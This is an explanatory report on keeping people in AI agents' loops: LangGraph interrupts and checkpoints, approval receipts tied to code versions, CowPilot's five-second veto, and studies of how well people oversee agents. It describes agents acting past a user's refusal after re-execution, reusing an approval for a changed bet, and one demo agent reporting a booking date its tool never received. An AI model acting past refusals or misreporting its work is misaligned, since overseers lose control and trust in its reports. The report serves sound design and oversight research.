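# Human-in-the-loop agent frameworks: pausing for approval, working side by side, and the limits of turn-based oversight

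## What does it mean to keep a person in an agent's loop?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools such as a web search, a mailbox or a booking system and reading what comes back. A human-in-the-loop agent is designed to let a person act on the work before it ends. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey of the field by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), describes the person as providing "additional information, feedback, or control" and sorts human feedback by when it comes. A person can set goals and limits before the agent starts, step in during the run, or judge the result afterwards. Judging the result may improve the next run but can't change the finished one, so most of the design effort goes into letting people step in during the run.

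Developers have approached that period in three main ways. Interrupts pause the agent. In suggest-then-execute supervision, the agent shows each action and carries it out unless the person objects. In shared workspaces, the person and the agent can both act.

### The agent's cycle

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) traces the working pattern of most current agents to ReAct, a 2023 method in which a language model alternates between reasoning, acting and observing. An ordinary computer program sends the model the user's instruction and a description of the available tools. The model writes out its reasoning, then either gives a final answer or requests a tool with particular inputs. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends the whole text back to the model. Each pass through this cycle is a step. According to Anthropic's documentation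 for its own agent software, the run ends when the model returns an answer without requesting a tool. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action, verifying results and repeating until the task is complete.

The model therefore receives new information about the outside world at every step, through the tool results, but in the simplest version it receives the user's instructions only once, at the start.

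Suppose a user asks an agent to organise a dinner for a team of twelve next Thursday. The agent searches for venues, compares prices, emails the team a proposed plan, books a table at an Italian restaurant and pays the deposit. Partway through, the user decides that an outdoor barbecue would be better. If the agent is still comparing restaurants, the change wastes only a few searches. Once the proposal has gone out, twelve people are expecting Italian food, and once the deposit is paid, the user may also lose money.

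### Why one instruction is often not enough

People often find out what they want by looking at something they don't want. Our dinner host may not have thought of a barbecue until the draft plan included three dark dining rooms. Wang and Lu (2025) write in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* that in professional work generally, goals change, new constraints turn up, and people frequently discover what the problem is by working on it. They complain that users of current agents can rarely revise a step midway. Zhai and colleagues add that a user watching an agent work may notice, for example, a forgotten constraint or a change in priorities, and that such changes become more likely as tasks get longer. This is plausible, but both groups assume it, and neither counts how often users change their minds during a run.

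Sometimes an agent carries out a good instruction badly. It might misread a closing time in step two, and every later step then builds on that mistake. Zou and colleagues give this chaining of errors as one reason to doubt that full autonomy suits many real applications. Automatic checks can catch some of these errors. Anthropic advises users of its coding agent to supply a test that the agent can run, because otherwise the user has to notice every mistake. That advice works well for software but less well for planning a team dinner, because a program can confirm that a restaurant seats twelve but can't test whether the team will enjoy the evening.

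Circumstances change too. The forecast improves, or a colleague turns out to be allergic to shellfish. An agent with the right tools could look up the forecast, but somebody would have to tell it about the allergy.

The more decisions an agent makes alone, the more likely it is that at least one will go against what the user would have wanted. Suppose, for illustration, that each decision has a 2% chance of doing so, and that these chances are independent. The chance that every decision suits the user is then about 90% over five decisions and about 36% over fifty.

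### Supplying information, authorising an action, changing the goal

"Human involvement" covers several jobs, and a design that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

A person's simplest role is to supply information the agent lacks. Zou and colleagues mention login credentials, payment details, expert knowledge and clarification of anything ambiguous. The dinner agent might need to know the budget per head, or which of two colleagues named Sam is coming. In such cases the agent can often tell that something is missing and ask for it.

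Authorising an action is a different job, because the agent already has everything it needs to pay the deposit except permission. Developers know in advance which tools spend money or send messages, so they can usually predict where approval will be needed and have the program stop there every time.

A user who asks for a barbecue changes the goal. The agent has no gap to detect, and no tool call marks the right moment to ask, because the new preference is known only to the user and may not have existed a minute earlier. Zhai and colleagues include this in their formal model of an agent's run, which treats the agent's thoughts, actions and observations as events inside the run and a user's revision as an event from outside, at a time the agent cannot predict.

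Zou and colleagues divide the human's role slightly differently, into information, feedback and control, with control covering the power to override, redirect or halt the agent. Control therefore includes both refusing to pay a deposit and switching to a barbecue. It helps to separate the two when designing an agent, because a developer can plan when the agent will ask for permission but not when the user will change their mind. They can overlap in practice, since a user who is asked to approve the deposit may refuse it and ask for a barbecue in the same reply. But if the user had thought of the barbecue two minutes after the payment, the approval request would not have helped.

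### Turns, waiting and working at the same time

A turn is a stretch during which only one party may act while the other waits. In a turn-based version of the dinner, the user types the request and waits while the agent searches, drafts a plan and hands it back. The agent then waits while the user reads the plan and writes a reply. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* calls ordinary arrangements like this "turn-based loops". Each prompt starts a run, which stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context. The guide recommends these loops for shorter tasks.

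A design is blocking if the agent stops until the person answers. The dinner agent reaches the deposit, asks for permission and waits. If the user is in a two-hour meeting, the booking makes no progress for two hours, and another party may take the table.

In a non-blocking, or asynchronous, design, either side can send a message or act without the other having to stop. The agent can ask about the deposit and, while it waits, do something that doesn't depend on the answer, such as collecting dietary requirements. The user can also send a note saying "nowhere with stairs" while the agent is searching.

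Work is concurrent when the person and the agent work at the same time. For example, the user phones the park office about a barbecue pitch while the agent compares restaurants.

Asynchronous and concurrent work are easy to confuse. Work is asynchronous if neither the user nor the agent has to wait for the other, and concurrent if both work at the same time. Suppose the agent finishes a draft in the evening, the user comments on it at midnight, and the agent addresses the comments at six while the user is asleep. This is asynchronous because neither held the other up, but it isn't concurrent because they never worked at the same time. Concurrent work is always asynchronous, since an agent that is blocked waiting for the user isn't working.

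The word "synchronous" causes some confusion in the literature. Programmers usually use it for a call that blocks until the answer comes back, but Zou and colleagues use it for a live exchange in which people expect prompt replies, like a phone call. This broader meaning lets them treat the order of work (one by one or simultaneous) and its timing (synchronous or asynchronous) as independent dimensions, with all four combinations possible. For example, two parties on a live call can edit the same plan at once.

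Being non-blocking also doesn't guarantee that an agent reads a message in time to act on it. An agent could accept the barbecue message the moment the user sends it, store it, and open it only after paying the deposit. Neither the user nor the agent would have had to wait, but the user would still have to cancel the Italian restaurant.

### Longer tasks, and work that still needs checking

These distinctions mattered less when agents worked for a minute or two at a time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the 50% time horizon, now the most common measure of the length of an agent's work. It is the time that skilled humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The paper estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, then a frontier OpenAI model, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In an update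 published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to a news summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the tasks that METR added are estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original set.

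A time horizon measures human working time. An agent may finish the same task much faster, so a horizon of 110 minutes does not mean that a user waits 110 minutes. As horizons grow, the agent does more work and makes more decisions between the instruction and the result. A 50% horizon also means that half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail. The exact length of a horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For o3's 110 minutes, that gives a range of about 48 minutes to a little over four hours.

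Models do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that one of METR's newer tests asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where she works. None of them met the standard the institute sets for its employees, including the two that lead its own capabilities index. So agents now work for long stretches between human checks, and much of that work still isn't good enough to accept unread.

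### Origins in mixed-initiative interfaces

The idea that a person and a program should share the lead is much older than language models. The term "mixed-initiative" appears in the title of Carbonell's 1970 MIT thesis, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*. The text interface designers still go back to is Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, from 1999. Researchers were then divided between those who wanted software agents to act on users' behalf and those who wanted better tools for users to operate directly. Horvitz proposed combining the two. Ferguson and Allen (2005) quote a later definition in which he refers to a "natural interleaving of contributions by users and automated services".

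Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 example messages to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. Several of Horvitz's twelve principles could serve as advice for people building agents today. Users should be able to stop the service easily, and wrong guesses should do little harm. When uncertain, the program should do less, but do it correctly. For example, if LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week.

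The choice between acting and holding back follows from expected utility. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Let b be the benefit of acting over not acting when the user does want it, and h the harm of acting over not acting when the user doesn't. Acting is the better choice when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h, which puts the threshold at

p* = h / (h + b).

The more harm an unwanted action does, the surer the program has to be that the user wants it. Horvitz then adds the option of asking the user. A question is a small nuisance if the user wanted the action, and far better than an unwanted action if the user did not. This option creates two thresholds for the program's certainty. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

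Suppose, using invented numbers on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1, that paying the dinner deposit is worth 1 if the user wants it paid and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wants it paid and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.8 in those two cases. The agent should then do nothing if p, the probability that the user wants the deposit paid, is below about 0.29, pay without asking if p is above about 0.89, and ask in between. If the restaurant instead takes a free reservation that the user can cancel, a mistaken action is worth 0.7 rather than 0, and the upper threshold drops to 0.5. An agent that is 80% sure of the user's wishes should therefore reserve the table without asking but ask before it pays a deposit.

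The values also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work, and he timed LookOut's offers by studying how long people looked at a message before they turned to the calendar. If a user ignored one of its questions, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It could do this because it had no half-finished work to resume. An agent that asks about a deposit already has a venue chosen and a proposal in twelve inboxes, and it must be able to resume the work when the answer comes, perhaps after a long wait.

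## How does an agent pause for a person and then carry on?

Agent frameworks save the run to storage and stop the program while they wait for the user's answer. When it arrives, they rebuild the run from the saved copy, called a checkpoint. Leaving the program running, with the half-organised dinner in its memory, is the simplest way to wait, but it only works for a minute or two. Over an afternoon it ties up an idle machine, and if the machine restarts, the agent loses the venue it chose and the record of who has already received the proposal.

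### An interrupt in LangGraph

LangGraph is an open-source framework from the company LangChain. Developers use it to write an agent as a graph of nodes. Each node is an ordinary function that does one part of the job, such as calling the language model or searching for venues, and the connections between nodes determine which one runs next. All the nodes share a record called the state, which in the dinner example would hold the plan, the chosen restaurant and the messages so far.

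To pause the run, the developer calls a function named `interrupt()` inside a node. LangChain's documentation lists two other requirements. One is a checkpointer, the component that saves and loads checkpoints. The other is a thread ID, which tells the checkpointer which saved run to load. Suppose a node is about to pay the restaurant's deposit:

1. The node calls `interrupt("Pay the £120 deposit?")`. The call can also pass on any data that fits the JSON text format, such as the date and the number of guests.
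2. The call raises an exception, the signal that programs normally use to report errors. The exception stops the node partway through, and LangGraph catches it.
3. The checkpointer saves the state under the thread ID.
4. LangGraph returns the question to the application that started the run, and the application shows it to the user.
5. The run waits until the user answers. LangGraph sets no time limit.
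6. The application starts the graph again with the same thread ID and a resume command, `Command(resume=True)`. LangGraph loads the checkpoint and runs the node again. This time `interrupt()` returns the value `True` instead of stopping the node, and the node pays the deposit.

To the developer, `interrupt()` looks like an ordinary function that returns an answer, though the answer may take a week. If the checkpointer writes to a database, a different machine can resume the run. LangChain also supplies an in-memory checkpointer, but it is only good for testing because a restart erases the saved state.

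LangGraph can also pause at static breakpoints, which the developer sets before or after chosen nodes. The run stops there every time, and the application then resumes it with an empty input. LangChain recommends these breakpoints for debugging and advises against them for human oversight. An `interrupt()` call is part of the node's code, so the developer can make it conditional. The dinner agent could ask about any deposit above £50 and pay smaller ones without asking. This is a crude form of Horvitz's rule that a program needs more certainty when a mistake would do more harm.

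### Why the email goes out twice

When LangGraph reruns the node in the last step, it starts from the node's first line, because the exception that paused the node discarded its place in the code and its temporary variables. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that LangGraph takes a full snapshot of the state only after a round of nodes has finished, and that a run can resume only from such a snapshot. Any code in the node above the `interrupt()` call therefore runs a second time.

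Suppose the developer has put the whole booking into one node:

```
node arrange_dinner(state):
    send_email(team, state.plan)        # runs again on resume
    approved = interrupt("Pay the £120 deposit?")
    if approved:
        pay_deposit(state.restaurant)
```

The team gets the proposal once before the pause and again after the user approves the deposit. If the node asked three questions one after another, each answer would restart it, and the team would get the email four times. The usual fix is to split the node:

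```
node announce(state):
    send_email(team, state.plan)

node ask(state):
    approved = interrupt("Pay the £120 deposit?")
    return {approved: approved}

node pay(state):
    if state.approved:
        pay_deposit(state.restaurant)

order: announce → ask → pay
```

LangGraph now saves a checkpoint after `announce` finishes. When the user answers, only `ask` starts again, which is harmless because no code in it comes before the question.

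The split does not protect against crashes. If the machine fails after the payment goes through but before `pay` finishes, a retry pays again. LangChain's *Durable execution* recommends idempotent operations, which have the same effect however often they run. For example, a payment request can carry an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the payment service detect and ignore repeats. Developers can also wrap each email or payment in a "task", whose saved result LangGraph reuses when it resumes.

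Other systems that save long-running programs work the same way. AWS's *Determinism during replay* describes functions on Amazon's cloud that start from the top each time they resume and skip only the steps whose results they have saved. By default, a step that is interrupted partway runs again. For card payments and one-off text messages, AWS tells developers to choose a setting that runs the step at most once. With that setting, a payment may not have happened after a badly timed crash, so somebody has to check whether it went through.

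Re-execution can also change the question that the user has already answered, which is harder to notice than a repeated email. *LangGraph HITL*, an undated blog post by the developer anton, demonstrates this with a toy betting agent. On the first pass, the node drew scores of 4 for Messi and 2 for Ronaldo and asked the user to approve a bet on Messi. The user said yes. On resumption, the node drew new scores of 1 and 5, switched its recommendation to Ronaldo, and treated the earlier yes as approval for the new bet. The scores were random numbers, but live prices or a fresh call to a language model could have the same effect. The post also reports that saved tasks failed to prevent the problem on LangChain's own server, with no error message, and recommends putting the calculation in a separate node.

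An agent can also ignore a person's refusal when it resumes. LangChain's library includes a component that places an interrupt before the tools the developer lists, and the developer can add a condition so that only some calls pause. LangChain's *human in the loop* guide warns that the condition runs again on resumption. If the call no longer needs review, the component ignores the person's answer and runs the tool, even if the answer was a rejection. For example, if the condition requires approval when the current price is above £100, and the price falls to £95 while the user is deciding, the agent could pay a deposit that the user refused.

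### Approving, editing and answering

LangChain's component gives the user four ways to reply. The user can approve the deposit as proposed, edit the call, for instance by changing the party from twelve to eleven, or reject it with a reason, such as "too expensive", which the model receives before it decides what to do next. The fourth reply, "respond", is for tools designed only to ask the user something, and the user's text becomes the tool's result. LangChain warns against using "respond" to refuse an action, because the model would receive "no, don't pay" as the output of a payment tool that had worked. It also advises keeping edits small, since a heavily altered call may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool more than once.

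Eino, a Go framework from the open-source project CloudWeGo, makes re-execution more explicit. According to CloudWeGo's tutorial *Chapter 7*, Eino calls an approval-gated tool twice. On the first call, the tool saves its inputs and returns an interrupt signal. On the second, Eino passes the tool the saved inputs, the person's decision, and an indication that it was interrupted before. If the person approves, the tool uses exactly the inputs they saw. This prevents the switch from Messi to Ronaldo, as long as those inputs describe the whole action. The person can also refuse and give a reason.

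An approval prompt can still leave out something that matters. In the example in CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, a user asks for a ticket to Beijing for Martin on 1 December 2025. The booking tool accepts only a destination, a name and a phone number, so the prompt shows those but no date. The user approves, and the agent reports that it has booked the ticket for 1 December, although the tool never received the date. This is a demonstration, and the tool only returns the word "success". But a real tool with the same gap would produce the same prompt, and the user would have to notice that the date was missing.

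In both frameworks the developer decides where the agent stops. Developers can instead let the model decide, by listing the person among its tools. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on LangGraph in which each person has a profile of their abilities, the information they hold and the decisions that need their authority. The agent breaks the task into parts and calls on the person when a part needs something in their profile. The person mostly answers questions, such as whether they would rather save money or have a better hotel, or which of two plots they like.

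In a test of the human-as-tool system, 32 people each did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with the system and one with an ordinary chat assistant that used the same model, GPT-4o. Half planned trips and half outlined stories. Travel plans met 86.7% of the constraints with the system and 72.7% with the chat assistant. A language model scored the stories, which averaged 68.4 with the system and 58.6 with the chat assistant, and human raters also preferred the stories made with the system. Participants reported less mental effort with the system on the stories, but the difference for travel was not statistically significant.

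These gains are large for a small study, and their cause is unclear. The human-as-tool system also followed rules for guiding, encouraging and questioning the participant, so the benefit may have come from the coaching as much as from the timing of the questions. Tang and colleagues report only significant results, and some participants said they felt "carried along" by the guidance. The tasks involved no real money or messages. With a real deposit, the design would fail if the model didn't recognise that it needed permission, because it would never call the person. An interrupt inside the payment tool stops the agent whether or not the model calls the person.

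Coding agents often run in a terminal, a text-only window where a proposed email may appear among pages of logs and the user must type out every correction. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) adds a review page that opens in a web browser. The agent sends its proposal to a small local server and waits. The user can then edit one paragraph of an email, ask for a rewrite of another and delete a third before allowing the agent to send the email. For a plan, the page shows each step as a card that the user can change, reorder or remove.

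In one walkthrough by Zhuang and colleagues, Claude Code had to plan the training of an image classifier. In the terminal, it asked the user to pick a software library without showing what would follow. In AgentClick, the user saw the whole plan and added two requirements before anything ran, one to save the model every ten epochs and one to keep the processor busy. In another walkthrough, a user edited and approved an email from a phone while the agent ran on a remote server. Zhuang and colleagues present these as illustrations and ran no controlled study, so we don't know whether people catch more mistakes with AgentClick.

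AgentClick connects to an agent through written instructions that the agent reads. It needs no changes to the agent's code, so it is easy to add to Claude Code or a similar agent. But the pause depends on the agent obeying those instructions, unless something else blocks the action.

### What waiting costs

If an agent has W minutes of work to do and stops n times for d minutes each, the task takes

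T = W + n × d.

If an agent pauses twelve times during two hours of work and waits ten minutes for each answer, the task takes 120 + 12 × 10 = 240 minutes, or four hours. The agent is idle for half of that time, and the user is interrupted every twenty minutes on average. If the user takes half an hour to answer each time, the same task takes eight hours.

Approvals may take longer than ten minutes. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026) gives a range of minutes to hours for human approvals and cites email data in which people typically took tens of minutes to reply. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), which is unrelated to Anthropic's guide of the same name, Pang, Chen and colleagues give timestamps for one real software change at MewDesign, the design company where they work. Agents there write, review and release code, and a person must approve each plan and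 each test release.

An agent posted the plan at 05:17. At 05:59 someone replied with the approval phrase and some extra words, but the system rejected the reply because it accepts only the exact phrase. The correct reply came at 08:03, more than two hours after that first attempt to approve. Later, the test release waited from 12:42 to 13:52 for its own approval. The two waits totaled 3 hours 56 minutes, or 44% of the almost nine hours between the plan and the verified test. This is a single case, and Pang and colleagues did not measure how much of the time anyone spent reviewing.

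Asking fewer questions is the most direct way to save time. A developer can group them, as LangChain's component does by default when the model proposes several calls at once. Putting twelve approvals into four groups of three would cut the four hours to 2 hours 40 minutes, if the user still needed ten minutes per group. Grouping works only for actions that don't depend on one another. For example, the user can't sensibly approve a deposit before the agent has found a restaurant.

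The agent can also work while it waits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design in which a call that needs approval immediately returns a reference number and an estimated wait. The system saves the details of that one call, the agent works on something else, and a notification arrives when the person has decided. If the agent could fill six of every ten minutes with useful work, the task would take 2 hours 48 minutes. The agent saves no time when all the remaining work depends on the person's decision.

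How much this matters depends on the job. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66% of survey respondents allowed their agents minutes or longer to respond, and that only five of the 20 deployments it examined through interviews needed real-time answers. Many of these agents did paperwork in the background and were still about ten times faster than the people who had done it before. However, the figures only measure tolerance for slow agents, and someone willing to wait an hour for a finished insurance form may not want to answer twelve questions about it.

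Waiting costs little in computing if the developer saves the run properly. *The Agent Board* (2026) compares three methods. An agent could wake up at intervals to check for a reply. Each check is a call to the model, at a cost c, and each adds to the history that the model must read next time, at an extra cost h. After n checks the total is

nc + h × n(n + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of n. An agent that checks every five minutes for two hours makes 24 calls. It could instead make a single tool call that returns only when the person replies, but the software around the agent tolerates such a call for minutes, not hours, and then the call fails. If the agent posts its question to a shared board and stops, it needs one call to post and one to resume, however long the wait. A person then becomes, in the paper's phrase, "a participant who happens to be slow". A LangGraph checkpoint has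 the same advantage, since LangGraph makes no model calls while it waits.

While a model processes a conversation, the graphics processor stores intermediate results as working memory so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. During a pause, this data can be kept in place, moved to cheaper memory, or discarded and recomputed later. Keeping it in place makes sense for a tool that answers in a second or two, but the other options become more attractive as the wait grows. For a wait of about half an hour, *Adaptive KV Retention* calculates that an extra second on resumption adds only 0.06% to the wait, while the idle data keeps occupying expensive memory that other users could use.

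### When the approval is out of date

Long waits create a further problem, because circumstances can change while the agent is paused. Suppose the agent asks the user at ten to approve a £120 restaurant deposit, and the user approves it at noon. By then the restaurant may want £200 or have given the table away. LangChain tells developers to look up prices, stock and policies again after a long interrupt, before the agent acts on the answer. That shows what has changed, but the program also needs a rule for deciding whether the old approval still counts.

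*Guarded Commits* (2026) considers an agent that proposes a change to a company's code. It points out that before agents, the person who approved such a change usually also held the login that put it into effect, so approval and action stayed together. Now the agent may hold the login while the person reviews the change on another screen. A log entry reading "Alice approved" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify which version of the change she saw or which policy she approved it under. *Guarded Commits* proposes storing those details with the approval and comparing them with the pending action when the agent tries to carry it out.

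At MewDesign, Pang and colleagues treat an approval as a receipt that the system can use once. It records seven things:

r = ⟨actor, action, target, version, scope, time issued, consumed⟩

Before the agent acts, the system checks that the approver had the right to approve the action, that the approval receipt names this piece of work and this environment, and that the action falls within the receipt's scope. The receipt must also be unused and unexpired. Most importantly, it must match the current version of the code. Each saved version has its own identifier, so even a one-character correction cancels the approval.

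This mattered for the software change in the earlier example. After the change had passed its tests, a review at 14:59 led to a new version, so the old approval and test results lapsed. An hour later, an automated reviewer found that the tests on display still referred to an earlier state of the code, and it stopped the process. During the study's three days, five changes reached the stage of a version-bound test release, of which three went ahead and two stopped.

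This shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would fail. Pang and colleagues had no comparison group, and the system's main designer analysed the records. They also acknowledge that someone could change the code in the short gap between checking the version and acting on it.

An approval may no longer hold if circumstances have changed, even when the work still matches what the person approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an invoice payment before the company blocks the supplier. The invoice hasn't changed, but the payment should no longer go ahead. The paper's system therefore ties each approval to the state of the relevant records as well as to the amount and recipient. It also marks the approval as used just before acting, so that a retry after a crash stops rather than risking a second payment.

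For the dinner, the developer would have to choose which details the approval should depend on. Restaurant, date and price are obvious choices. If the number of guests is included too, one colleague dropping out cancels the approval, and the user has to confirm a booking they would have been happy with anyway. This strictness adds to the waiting. If a quarter of all approvals went stale before the agent could use them, the twelve approvals in the earlier calculation would take sixteen requests on average, and the four-hour task would take 4 hours 40 minutes.

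A receipt can still match in every detail after the user has changed plans and decided to have a barbecue instead. The program can catch this only if the user can withdraw the approval and the program checks for a withdrawal just before it pays.

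## What happens when the agent proposes each step and acts unless stopped?

Unlike an agent that must wait for approval, a suggest-then-execute agent shows its next action, waits briefly, and carries it out unless the user objects. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension that works this way.

In CowPilot, the user types in a task, such as booking a flight from New York to Pittsburgh. The agent reads the web page, chooses an action, highlights the button or text box it is about to use, and shows its reason. The user then has at most five seconds to reject the action or pause the agent. If the user does nothing, the agent carries out the action and suggests the next one.

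### Taking over and handing back

When the user pauses the agent and starts clicking, CowPilot records what they do. A browser reports every keystroke, scroll and mouse movement as a separate event, so even a short search produces a long and messy list. CowPilot sends this list to GPT-4o, which merges related events, drops those that look accidental and rewrites the rest in the format of the agent's own actions. If our dinner host took over to search for a barbecue pitch, the translation might look like this:

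```
recorded in the browser            added to the agent's history
input "b", "ba", "bar" ...         type(search_box, "barbecue pitch")
mouse passes over an advert        (dropped)
click on the search button         click(search_button)
```

When the user presses "resume", the agent chooses its next action using a history that includes the user's actions as well as its own, so it shouldn't repeat work the user has done. The user can take over and hand back control as often as they like. In one example from Huq and colleagues, the agent has to find a post in a forum called "space" and gets stuck on the list of forums. The user opens the right forum and presses "resume", and the agent finds the post and opens its comments.

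The history records what the user did but not why. GPT-4o adds a short description of each action, but it has to guess the purpose. If the host leaves an Italian restaurant's page and opens the park's website, the agent can't tell whether the price, the weather or the food was the problem. CowPilot also still makes the user and the agent take turns, and the paper on Collaborative Gym, another framework, criticises it for this.

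### Silence counts as consent

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a ten-level scale that automation researchers have long used. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and then acts. A LangGraph interrupt that asks for approval is at level 5, and CowPilot is at level 6.

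The difference matters most when the user isn't looking. Suppose the host goes to answer the door just as the agent is about to pay the restaurant's deposit. With an interrupt, the deposit is still unpaid when they come back. Under CowPilot's rule, the agent has paid it and may have gone on to order the wine, because the rule doesn't distinguish between a user who has read the suggestion and agreed with it and one who has left the room.

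In return, the agent spends very little time waiting. In the earlier calculation, twelve approvals at ten minutes each added two hours to the task, whereas twelve five-second windows add at most one minute. But the user has to watch the whole run to use those windows. Huq and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they would like CowPilot to pick out the few steps that need a person's attention.

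CowPilot also uses the same five-second countdown for every action, whether the agent is scrolling down a page or confirming a payment. Under Horvitz's rule, the agent would need to be more certain before making the payment. Huq and colleagues themselves list payments without explicit consent among the risks of web agents. A developer could keep the countdown for actions that are easy to undo and require an answer from the user for the rest. That wouldn't guarantee careful checking, since people also approve dangerous commands when asked directly, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

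Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, applies the same rule to whole plans. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin proposes a plan, waits thirty seconds for feedback by default, and then goes ahead. The plan often includes excerpts from the user's code, which may take longer than thirty seconds to read. Users can instead choose "Wait for my approval", which Cognition recommends for complex tasks.

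### What can a person judge in five seconds?

Five seconds is enough to catch a visibly wrong click. Huq and colleagues found that people often stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or did something plainly mistaken, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order.

Other mistakes are much harder to see. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to supervise Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. Two people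 spotted this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

In another task, five of the ten attempts gave a wrong answer, and in most of those the agent hadn't scrolled down to the list of recipes it needed. A veto doesn't help with this kind of mistake, because the user can only stop steps the agent proposes, and the agent never proposed scrolling down.

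In a later study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent's finished answers were correct. They took between six and a half and nine minutes per answer on average, and judged 57% to 77% of the answers correctly, depending on the summary. The times aren't directly comparable with CowPilot's five seconds, because they include thinking aloud and filling in a form, and a whole run is more work to judge than a single step. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. CowPilot's user sees the process one step at a time, with a reason for each, and has less opportunity to notice that the steps don't make sense together.

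There is also some evidence that people check less when they don't have to respond. In an experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, 41 people supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers and labelled them as friendly, enemy or neutral. In one version, the person had to confirm each label. In another, the drones filed the labels themselves and the person could correct them afterwards. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 89.1% with confirmation and 88.5% without, but people left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected when no confirmation was needed. Rebensky and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference in uncorrected labels, and each five-minute mission contained only two wrong labels. They call the version without confirmation "veto", but it is at level 7 of the scale, where the computer acts first and then informs the human. CowPilot also treats silence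 as acceptance, but it gives the person a chance to stop each step before it happens.

### CowPilot's first trial

Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses self-hosted websites, with three of the authors acting as the users. They compared two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, each working alone and with a person, and also had people do the tasks without an agent. The step counts below are averages per task.

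| Who did the task | Success rate | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
| Llama 8B with a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |

The benefit of sharing a task depended heavily on the quality of the agent. With GPT-4o, the person took on average 1.14 of the 7.50 steps, or about 15%, and the success rate was roughly twice that of the agent alone. With Llama, the person took nearly half the steps, and the pair still finished fewer tasks than a person working alone. Some of the person's effort may have gone into recovering from the agent's wrong clicks, though Huq and colleagues don't analyse this.

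The gap between 48% and 95% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 89% and 95% is much less certain because it amounts to fewer than two tasks out of 27. The participants had built CowPilot, so they knew its weaknesses and had an interest in its success. They also repeated the same tasks in different modes and may have remembered the answers. Huq and colleagues acknowledge a possible ordering bias. The scoring wasn't fully independent, since the agent judged its own success and the user could overrule it.

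More importantly, the trial didn't test the five-second rule. It had no version in which the agent waited for approval, or in which the user could take over but saw no countdown. The higher success rate may have come entirely from letting a competent person fix mistakes. The trial also counted the person's clicks but not the time or attention they spent watching the agent's average of 6.36 steps.

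GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the tasks took only seven or eight steps. A stronger agent working for hours would give the user much more to watch, with mistakes further apart. The trial is reasonable evidence that an attentive expert can help a mediocre agent succeed on short tasks, but we can't infer much from it about ordinary users or longer work.

### Four ways of stepping in

In a larger study, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 20 to 30 used CowPilot with GPT-4o. Each did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choice. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 trajectories (records of a task from start to finish), with 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. The paper's averages per task add up to only about 500 human steps, so the 1,476 may include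 raw browser events or discarded attempts. Participants could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, which probably makes the collaboration look smoother than it was.

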